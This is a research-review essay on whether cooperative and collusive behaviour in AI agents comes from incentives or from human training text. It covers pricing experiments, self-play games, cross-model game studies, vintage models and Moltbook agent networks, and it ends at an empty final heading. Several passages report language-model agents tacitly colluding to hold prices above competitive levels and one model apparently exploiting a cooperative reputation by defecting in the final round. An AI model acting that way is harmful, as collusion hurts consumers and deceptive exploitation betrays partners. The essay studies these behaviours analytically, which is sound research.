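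Q-learners reach high prices without human examples, so such examples aren't necessary for collusion in this market, but that doesn't explain why language models collude. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient language-model agents settled on a high price after about 195 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands of periods for Q-learners. The language models must have learned most of what they needed in training. They could have used this knowledge to reason about the payoffs, or repeated the advice in business writing that price wars are ruinous.

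Fish and colleagues leave open which part of training makes models avoid price wars. They also point out that later models may learn to collude from papers and court cases about algorithmic collusion.

Comparing how both kinds of agent respond to several changes is more informative than comparing one outcome.

| Change | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Future profit counts for little or nothing | Profit gain falls to about 16% or somewhat more | Prices fall to the competitive level |
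| Two sellers become three, then four | Profit gain falls from 85% to 64%, then 56% | Prices go from 22% above the two-seller competitive level to 36%, then 11% |
| The other seller cuts its price | The agent cuts its own price sharply, then raises it again | With the profit prompt, GPT-4 lowers its price by about 1 cent for a 10-cent cut |
| The prompt changes but the payoffs don't | No prompt to change | Prices can change a great deal |

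Both groups' behavior depends on future profit, which fits a common response to incentives. Their reactions to price cuts look different, but they were measured differently, with the figure for Q-learners coming from forced cuts and the one for GPT-4 from ordinary price movements. An experimenter could force the same cut on both kinds of agent and compare how prices recover. If the recoveries matched across 20 versions of the market with different costs and demand, a shared response to payoffs would be much more likely than if they matched in only one.

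Another test, putting the two kinds of agent in one market, is hard to interpret. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a trained Q-learner, prices didn't settle within 1,000 rounds and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. This could mean that the two kinds collude in incompatible ways. But Q-learners also fail at first to collude with unfamiliar Q-learners, and may need far more than 1,000 rounds to adjust.

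### Go and chess openings

Board games let researchers compare a learner's play with centuries of human records. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games. During training it discovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that human players had developed, and later came to prefer some variations that professionals hadn't known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them late.

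Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, from each of the popular human openings tested. It had also found those openings itself during training.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's neural network, although it had never seen a human game. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time many of these concepts became predictable.

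AlphaZero reached this knowledge by a different route from humans. In early human records, nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero began by trying all first moves about equally and then narrowed its choice. These different histories are what we'd expect from separate origins, so the similar openings are good evidence of convergence. Later work also found differences in how AlphaZero played after training. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identified features of AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn the new concepts.

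Strong chess and Go players have an unusually good reason to converge on similar play, wherever they started. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent. In most group behavior, by contrast, the best action depends on what the others usually do.

### Diplomacy without human games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need help from one another to gain much of it. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they must signal cooperation through their moves.

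The agent DORA learned Diplomacy by self-play alone. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), it became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it settled near an equilibrium that "differs radically" from the play of agents trained on human games. A single human-trained agent lost badly among copies of DORA, and a single DORA did no better than average among human-trained agents.

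DORA had a mediocre result among human-trained agents, but a human-trained agent did even worse among copies of DORA, so DORA's result doesn't mean it was weak. Each type of agent had learned conventions that worked best among its own type. The rules and rewards were the same for both, so incentives alone can't explain why human-trained agents follow human conventions.

Agents trained on human data can also drift away from those conventions. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games, then continued its training with self-play. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), such self-play made an agent stronger when playing with similar agents but weaker when playing with agents that imitated humans.

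The 2022 paper builds on a method that keeps an agent close to human play. Instead of maximizing expected payoff alone, the agent chooses its strategy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, $\tau$ is a model of how humans play, and the last term measures how far the agent departs from it. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people attack 20% of the time and support an ally 80% of the time, and attacking is worth one point more. The agent attacks 22% of the time if $\lambda$ is 10, 40% if it is 1, and 93% if it is 0.25. The number $\lambda$ thus sets the balance between imitation and incentives. Developers often add a similar penalty when they train language models with rewards, which is one more reason why human habits can survive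 that training.

### Tools and languages that nobody taught

Teamwork can also develop without human examples. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. Hiders earned a reward when all of them stayed out of sight, and seekers earned one when they spotted any hider. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, so the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to take the ramps away. The researchers counted six phases of strategy, including one the designers hadn't intended, in which the seekers rode on top of boxes.

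The hide-and-seek experiment shows that competition and a shared team reward can lead agents to build together and divide tasks in a simple way. It is weaker evidence about agents that share findings but are scored individually, because a hider that helped its teammates also raised its own reward.

Rewarding agents for communicating does not necessarily produce human-like language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two agents exchange symbols so that one could learn the properties of an object that only the other could see. The agents invented codes that earned nearly perfect rewards, but most of the codes lacked the structure of human language, in which words for parts of a meaning combine to express the whole.

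Suppose there are four colors, four shapes and four patterns, which make 64 objects. A human-like code needs only 12 words, one for each property. But if the agents have 64 symbols, they can give each object its own symbol and do just as well. The rewards don't favor the human-like code until something makes the other codes harder to use. Kottur and colleagues obtained more human-like codes by restricting how the agents could communicate. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) continues research on the question with agents that forage together.

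When language-model agents post their findings in clear English, the English therefore comes from human text, even if incentives explain the posting.

### Three ways to misread a from-scratch result

The designer may have built the behavior into the environment. Calvano and colleagues gave their agents a list of prices that ran from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. When they extended the list only downward, the profit gain fell, though it stayed above 60%. The risk is greater for behavior such as sharing. If an experimenter gives from-scratch agents a message board, a "post result" button and a reward for the group's total score, the agents will probably learn to press the button. It would be more surprising, and better evidence, if they learned to share when each agent was rewarded only for its own tasks and lost some of that reward by sharing. Running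 simple rule-following agents in the same environment can show how much of the result requires learning.

A learner may fail to develop the behavior only because it is weak. Frick notes that in standard control tasks, neural-network learners routinely fail to find any sensible strategy in around two-thirds of trials. The experimenter should first check that the learner can solve a problem with a known answer. Fish and colleagues did this with language models by having each one set prices as the only seller. Of the five models, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs. If a from-scratch learner fails such a test, we can learn nothing about collusion from it. Many behaviors of language-model agents are too complex for today's from-scratch learners, which can't read a research paper or write a complaint. Researchers have to reduce such behavior to a simple game, and the result may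 not apply to the original behavior.

Finally, a cause that is enough to produce a behavior in one system may not be what produces it in another. Q-learners raise prices after hundreds of thousands of periods of profit and loss. A language model may write about avoiding a price war before it has seen any sales, which an experimenter can easily check by reading its notes from the first period. If those notes already mention avoiding a price war, the idea can't have come from experience in this market. The model may have worked it out from the instruction to maximize long-run profit or learned it from business writing. To find out which, a researcher could retrain the model on data that excludes writing about price wars and run it in the same market.

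## Comparing model families that share training data

When a behavior is too complex for agents trained from scratch, researchers can run the same experiment on language models from several developers. If agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini models all share their findings, this does not establish that incentives produced the sharing separately in each family. The models' training data overlap, so all three families could have copied the behavior from humans.

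But these families have too much training data in common. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also had Wikipedia and collections of books in common. If a few thousand well-known accounts of teamwork are enough to teach a model to share, all of these families could have learned it from the same pages.

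Models also learn from each other. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers often use existing models to write training examples for new ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as closely related because all of them learned from the web, directly or through other models. A habit that began in one company's model can therefore turn up in a rival's, so two models that share a habit may not be independent cases (Galton's problem).

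### Twenty-five models in 38 games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, making 826,990 decisions in total. The prompts described the payoffs in words, gave the number of rounds and the full history, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F. The basic prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the sharing game.

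The models were close together on some measures. In coordination games, the two players' choices matched in 62% to 85% of rounds, depending on the model. Scores for strategic depth, which reflect how far a model reasons about what others will do, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

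The models differed much more in cooperation than in coordination, with a coefficient of variation for cooperation of about 0.52, calculated from the published rates. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Affonso describes this as a 48-fold difference, which sounds more dramatic than it is because dividing by a rate near zero produces a huge ratio.

The models at the two extremes also faced different sets of opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and fixed programs, such as one that always copies its partner's last move. The other nine, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs. Still, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% among the 16 and from 23.0% to 71.5% among the nine, so the choice of opponents can't explain most of the spread.

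Cooperation also changed a great deal between generations. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Larger models don't fit either trend well. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%). All of these models now have successors, and we can't predict from this pattern how they would play.

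The developer's identity seems to matter less than Affonso suggests in calling it the dominant predictor of cooperation. Grouping all 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in the published rates, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Anthropic's four largest models cooperated at similar rates, from 69.0% to 71.5%, but its two cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time.

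### Play in the last round

The models knew that each social dilemma would last ten rounds. The table shows how often five of them cooperated at the start and near the end.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

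People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of these games. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini 3 Pro builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it once nobody can retaliate.

Opus 4.6 may have followed a simpler rule, which was to copy its partner's last move. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected. A player that follows this rule and ignores when the game ends would show no drop in cooperation in round 10. Affonso accepts that the Claude models may not apply the textbook reasoning about last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection fits that reasoning, but the model could have worked the reasoning out from the payoffs or learned it from a textbook.

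### What agreement and disagreement can show

Affonso attributes the models' similar strategic skill to the mathematical and logical text they all learned from, and their different levels of cooperation to each developer's post-training. If that is right, the models agree because they inherited the same skill from shared text, not because they converged on it. This is plausible because textbooks explain most of these games and give the solutions. But incentives would also explain the agreement. Coordination games reward players for matching their partners, and developers commonly reward their models for correct reasoning. The models probably had both influences, so we can't determine which one mattered by comparing them.

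The measure may also exaggerate the agreement. A model's coordination rate depends on its partners' choices as well as its own, unlike its cooperation rate, which counts only its own. The 16 models that played each other had nearly the same partners, which makes their average coordination rates more similar.

The disagreement is more informative. The models played with the same payoffs and rules, yet some cooperated in most rounds and others almost never did, so payoffs alone don't determine the behavior. Training text that all the models share can't explain the difference either. It probably comes from what developers do differently, including how they select text and what they reward in post-training. *COOPSHIFT* likewise found that cooperation changed after pretraining. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles makes them more cooperative, but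 notes that observing finished models can't establish the cause.

Still, 24 of the 25 models cooperated more often after a partner cooperated than after a partner defected. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. Returning favors benefits an agent when its partners do the same, and people have written about it for thousands of years, so this habit is consistent with both incentives and copying from humans.

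### How many independent cases there are

Researchers who survey people in clusters, such as pupils in the same schools, use a standard correction for likeness within a cluster. Applied to models, it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated models that would provide as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $m$ is the number per developer, and $r$ is the correlation between models from the same developer. Every model counts in full if $r$ is 0, while each developer counts only once if $r$ is 1.

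With 25 models from seven developers, $m$ averages about 3.57. If $r$ is 0.8, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{25}{1 + 2.57 \times 0.8} \approx 8.2$$

The 25 models are therefore worth about eight independent cases.

The formula assumes that each developer has the same number of models. Affonso tested eight from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Applying the formula to each developer separately and adding the results gives 7.7 cases, but a researcher gets that much information only by giving less weight to each model from a large family. A plain average over all 25 models is worth only about 5.2 cases, because 20 of them come from three developers.

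The right value of $r$ depends on the behavior. The published cooperation rates suggest a value of only about 0.23, though seven developers are too few for a precise estimate. At that value, the models would count as about 13 independent cases. For a skill on which one developer's models nearly always agree, $r$ could be much higher than 0.8.

So far, this treats models from different developers as unrelated. Suppose instead that shared web text gives any two of them a correlation of $\rho$. With seven developers of equal size, the effective number becomes

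$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (r-\rho)/7 + (1-r)/25}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3 and $r$ is still 0.8, the 25 models count as about 2.6 cases instead of 8.2. Adding more developers would help very little, because the number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3.

Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from these models alone. If shared text made all of them more cooperative, the data would look the same as if they had all responded to incentives in the same way. Researchers need either networks whose training they control or models that didn't learn from the same text.

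### What makes networks alike inside

Li and colleagues took the first approach by training pairs of small networks and varying what each pair had in common. In one set of experiments, they changed the proportion of training examples that both networks received, from none to all, which is like varying how much ancestry they share. In another, they gave both networks the same images but varied the tasks, which is like varying how similar their selection pressures are. For example, one network might learn to recognize a shape and the other a digit in the same picture, or both might learn to name the shape, the digit and the color.

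To compare the networks' internal activity, they used a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' responses to the same inputs, with each unit's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose each network has one unit and receives three inputs. If the responses are (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2), CKA is 1 because they differ only in scale. If the second network instead responds with (1, −2, 1), CKA is 0.

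Networks generally became more alike as they shared more data or more tasks. Li and colleagues measured the strength of each relationship by its mutual information, which is zero if knowing how much networks share doesn't help predict how similar they are. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 when both increased together.

These results show that sharing either training data or tasks can make networks alike. Commercial language models share both, since their developers train them on similar text for similar work. But we can't conclude that tasks matter more than data in language models. The figure for shared tasks comes from a single type of image classifier, while the figure for shared data averages over several types of network. In the experiments with small language models, changing the task also changed the text.

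Networks can also be alike without any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612. Untrained networks of the same designs, with random settings, averaged 0.864. They had learned nothing from text or rewards, so their similarity must come from their related designs and from receiving the same problems. Without this control, a researcher could easily have taken 0.612 as evidence that training had made the models converge.

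Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Two models could therefore represent a payoff table in much the same way and still make different choices. Nobody has tested this with the models and games that Affonso used.

### Vintage models as distant relatives

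A vintage model is less closely related to modern models than they are to each other, because its training text predates the web. In the calculation above, a model unrelated to the others would add one full case, however many web-trained models were already in the sample. A vintage model should add less than that, because it also learned from human writing, but more than another Claude or GPT model would.

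Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. talkie-lm, the account that publishes both models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

The 1931 cutoff removes some important sources on group behavior, including work on the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from 1950, and the 1939 factory study *Management and the Worker*. But many older sources remain. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 about merchants who conspire to raise prices, and Frederick Taylor complained in 1911 about workers who deliberately worked slowly. An experimenter can therefore use talkie to test whether a behavior depends on game theory textbooks or the web, but not whether it depends on human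 examples in general.

In its notes on the models, talkie-lm warns that the twins' training texts have quite different mixes of subjects as well as different dates. Old text also contains many scanning errors. For a given amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or 70% after simple cleaning. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average, even excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930, although the two were similar in language understanding and arithmetic. If talkie shared fewer findings than its twin, that might just be because it was less able to follow the task.

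Some modern text also got into the training data, for instance through misdated documents or new introductions to old books. As a result, talkie can produce information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Post-training added more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, trained talkie to produce the kind Claude preferred, and finally trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The chat version is therefore partly a descendant of Claude, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can represent the past, found that no model was fully free of a style that language models share. Talkie's base model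 is therefore the better choice for experimenters who want a distant relative.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep out more of this influence when they built TypewriterLM. The answers in its post-training examples could use only words from a historical source, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples. The table compares the two models, using their post-trained versions for the last two rows.

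| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of training text | 1930 | 1913 |
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Size of training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Events before the cutoff that it could describe | 53.3% | 20.3% |
| Events after the cutoff that it could describe | 0.9% | 0.6% |

TypewriterLM's lower leak rate is weak evidence of cleaner training text. The model also recalled far fewer events from before its cutoff, so it would recall less of any leaked text too. The two leak rates correspond to only about nine and seven events, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

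Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalog that dated some journals by the year the series began, which let later volumes pass the filter. The researchers also warn that modern social values may have leaked in, which a test of historical events would not detect. Leaked values could matter more for experiments on cooperation than leaked knowledge of historical events.

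A vintage model in another language would share even less training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model trained on pre-modern works, which should have almost no documents in common with talkie or TypewriterLM.

### Group experiments with vintage models

There appear to be no published experiments on groups of vintage agents. The closest study is *Time Machine Experiments*, in which Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict the model's moral judgments. The researchers relied mainly on short, structured tasks because talkie has trouble staying coherent in long conversations. They also point out that no available model differs from a vintage model only in its cutoff date.

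Vintage agents would need similarly short tasks. The naming game would work because each prompt contains only the rules and the agent's last five results. A ten-round game about two merchants who can share or withhold news would also work. Long discussions would not, because talkie can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, according to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the page for a converted copy of the model. If the rules take 300 tokens and four agents each write 100 tokens per round, talkie could fit only four rounds. TypewriterLM, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, could fit 19.

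The experimenter should first check that talkie and its web-trained twin can identify which option gives the larger reward, and then have groups of each model play the same game. If the two models' groups share equally often, training on modern text is probably not necessary for sharing. If talkie's groups share less, the result is harder to interpret, because the models also differ in ability and in the subject matter of their training data.

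A better experiment would also give both twins the same reward training, much as bacteriologists moved populations with different histories to the same new sugar. The experimenter would train several copies of each twin to see how much the results vary by chance. The rates below are invented and give the proportion of runs in which agents share their findings.

| | talkie | Web-trained twin | Gap |
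|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| After, if incentives dominate | 68% | 70% | 2 points |
| After, if the starting text still matters | 35% | 70% | 35 points |

If the gap closed, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence than agreement between Claude and GPT models, because the twins would have reached the same rate from different starting points and largely different text. If it stayed open, the experimenter would have to train talkie longer to find out whether it was just learning more slowly.

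## Judging agent populations that were observed, not controlled

The tests described so far need a researcher who can set the payoffs, change the training text or choose the models. Nobody has that control when agents meet on the open internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they exchanged messages, so researchers have to work from whatever records remain.

The most studied case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment, and vote posts up or down. Within days, agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, and journalists treated this as a sign of emergent machine intelligence.

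### How agents come to post

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on its owner's computer and lets a language model use tools and online accounts. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a file. To join Moltbook, the owner installs the site's instructions and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook at set intervals and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instructions as telling agents to "be the friend who shows up".

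The agents post because someone told them to. We should also expect them to write like forum users, because a page laid out like Reddit resembles many human discussions in their training text. Imitation would produce such posts whether or not the agents were rewarded for them. To learn more, we have to ask who caused a post, whether agents change through contact with each other, and whether they respond to rewards.

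### Finding the posts that people steered

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only on its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.44. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

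The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 agents had the five posts the method needs. It classified 15.3% of those agents as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between.

Li also looked for the first posts on six themes that had made the news, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness. Li could classify only four of the six first authors by timing. None of the four had regular timing, and Li concluded that people were behind most of the first posts. The timing result is weak evidence for this, because four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time.

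An agent's posts can also be unevenly spaced when no person is involved. An agent that checks the site on schedule but posts at only one in five checks, chosen at random, would score about 0.9. On February 5, in the middle of Li's data, Moltbook changed the interval between checks from four hours to half an hour. An agent that posted at every check for the five days before the change and the five days after would score 1.24, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

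Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing in the opposite way from Li. Of the 100 most active agents still present at the end of their data, 99 had irregular timing, and many typically left less than a minute between posts or comments, which suggests software working in bursts. The two results don't directly conflict, because Zerhoudi and colleagues pooled posts and comments, while Li left comments out. But irregular timing alone isn't enough to tell whether an account is run by a person or a script.

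Timing also can't detect steering that was done in advance. If an owner writes "found a religion" in the personality file, the agent will found one while keeping to a regular schedule. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outside observers can't see the prompts that configure Moltbook's agents.

We don't know how many people were behind the agents on Moltbook. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts, nearly all of which were each linked to only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had a default picture and no biography. Li also found four Moltbook accounts that together wrote 32.4% of the comments collected up to February 5, often on the same post within seconds of each other. Treating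 every account as an independent case would repeat the mistake that Galton pointed out.

### Comparing activity with human forums

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied 6,159 agents during Moltbook's first three and a half days. Some patterns looked human. A few agents did most of the writing, and a chain of about three replies, on average, connected any two agents. But 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, which did not look human.

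De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed 184,909 agents on Moltbook until October 6, collecting 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of comments per post was heavy-tailed, as on Reddit, with most posts getting few and a handful getting enormous numbers. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. But upvotes grew more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit. A Moltbook post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes (a scaling exponent of 0.79), compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

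The studies differ on how often agents answer each other. The last column below gives the share of reply links that ran in both directions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is included there, combined ten public datasets. On human platforms, the share is usually roughly 20% to 70%.

| Study | Period | Posts | Comments | Two-way links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
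| Li | First 14 days | 226,938 | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | To February 28 | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | To March 9 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Missing data could explain part of the spread. Li's data included only 11.6% of the comments, and a two-way link looks one-way when the reply is missing. If the sample were random and the agents in each two-way link had commented on each other only once, a true rate of 20% two-way links would appear as about 2%.

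Which threads a study counts also affects its results. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat, meaning that no comment was a reply to another. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that 13.2% were flat, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments. Short threads are more likely to be flat because they have fewer comments to reply to.

### Why a match with human statistics is weak evidence

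Simple rules can produce heavy tails. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) covers 1,201 agent accounts on a public wiki and presents a model of how agents chose a page to write on. In the model, a newcomer creates a new page with probability 0.26. Otherwise it picks at random one of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits and writes on the page listed there.

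A page that fills 20 of the list's 100 lines has a 14.8% chance of being edited next (0.74 × 0.20), against 0.74% for a page with one line. Each new edit returns the page to the top of the list, so pages that are ahead tend to stay ahead for a while. The model's agents have no language, goals or rewards, yet it predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 accounts, and the actual figure was 3.1%.

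Copying in this model means repeating what is on the screen, not imitating training text. Either behavior would produce the heavy tail, and so would agents choosing busy pages because more readers would see their work. We would therefore expect a match with Reddit whether the cause was imitation, incentives or neither. Holtz makes a similar point about short chains between agents, which arise in many networks that aren't social.

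A difference from human patterns doesn't show that incentives caused it either. Agents on Moltbook may rarely answer each other because their checklist sends them to the newest posts, or because they don't remember whom they met. They may rarely quarrel because post-training made them polite. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents commented much more than they voted because the checklist included commenting but not voting. That may explain why votes were scarce, but not why upvotes grew with discussion size to the power of 0.79, since a general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion on large and small discussions. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia tested four other explanations, including downvotes and the author's standing, and rejected them all. The cause is still unknown, and nothing suggests that agents gained by voting this way.

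Researchers also need human text as a control. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop was probably not specific to agent-written text.

### Do agents change through contact?

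If agents influence each other, an agent should write differently after interacting with others. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this on Moltbook in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They took up to 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post and 20 it wrote afterward, and measured how similar in meaning each set was to that post. For comparison, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

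The comparison matters because a community's topics change over time. If an agent's similarity to the post rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but its similarity to a random post also rose by 0.04, the whole community had probably moved toward that subject. In the real data, the average change was about zero, similar to the change for random posts. Agents with at least ten posts also didn't shift in a common direction between the first and second halves of their history, or move toward the community's average.

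Li, Li and Zhou looked for a change that lasts into an agent's later posts. Two studies whose findings seem to contradict theirs measured what an agent writes while the other text is in its prompt. Feng and colleagues found that when the first comment in a thread was hostile, 25.9% of the later ones were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. On the wiki, when the wording on a page conflicted with the wording in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. Agents could easily be influenced in this way without any lasting change, especially if the earlier text is no longer in their prompt when they write later posts. The hostility figures may also reflect topics that provoke hostility from everyone.

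### Do agents respond to votes?

Feng and colleagues conclude that agents respond strongly to votes. For each of about 45,000 agents, they calculated what share of the agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was around 60% for the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval) and about 35% for those with much less.

They had no comparison with what would happen if votes had no effect. If the top post is equally likely to be any of an agent's $n$ posts, the average share that comes later is

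$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

which is 33% for three posts, 45% for ten and close to 50% for a hundred. The 35% could therefore come from agents that wrote only three or four posts. The 60% is higher than chance predicts, but attention was easiest to get at the start. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the change of February 5. If an agent's best-received post tends to be an early one, most of its posts will come later even if it ignores votes.

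Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their stated personality after their top-voted post. But agents' posts grew less like their stated personalities over time anyway. Posts that created units of a crypto token made up 57% of the data, and well over half of these appeared on February 9 alone. An agent that started writing such posts would seem to have drifted from its personality, regardless of the votes it had received.

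Li, Li and Zhou used a better test. They divided each agent's history into groups of posts, for example ten at a time, and asked whether the next group was closer in meaning to the highest-scoring 30% of the previous group and further from the lowest-scoring 30%. Then they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, so agents did not seem to adapt their posts to votes.

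Their result is more convincing, though it concerns what agents write, not how much they write. The votes may also have contained too little information to learn from, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no votes. Indifference to approval also doesn't clearly distinguish agents from humans. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) reports that awards given to people on Reddit hardly changed the content of their later posts.

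Studies disagree about whether agents with more votes also have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers and treats it as a sign of trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001. A few extreme accounts could explain the difference, such as one in Zerhoudi's data with 235,000 karma and four posts.

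### What natural experiments can add

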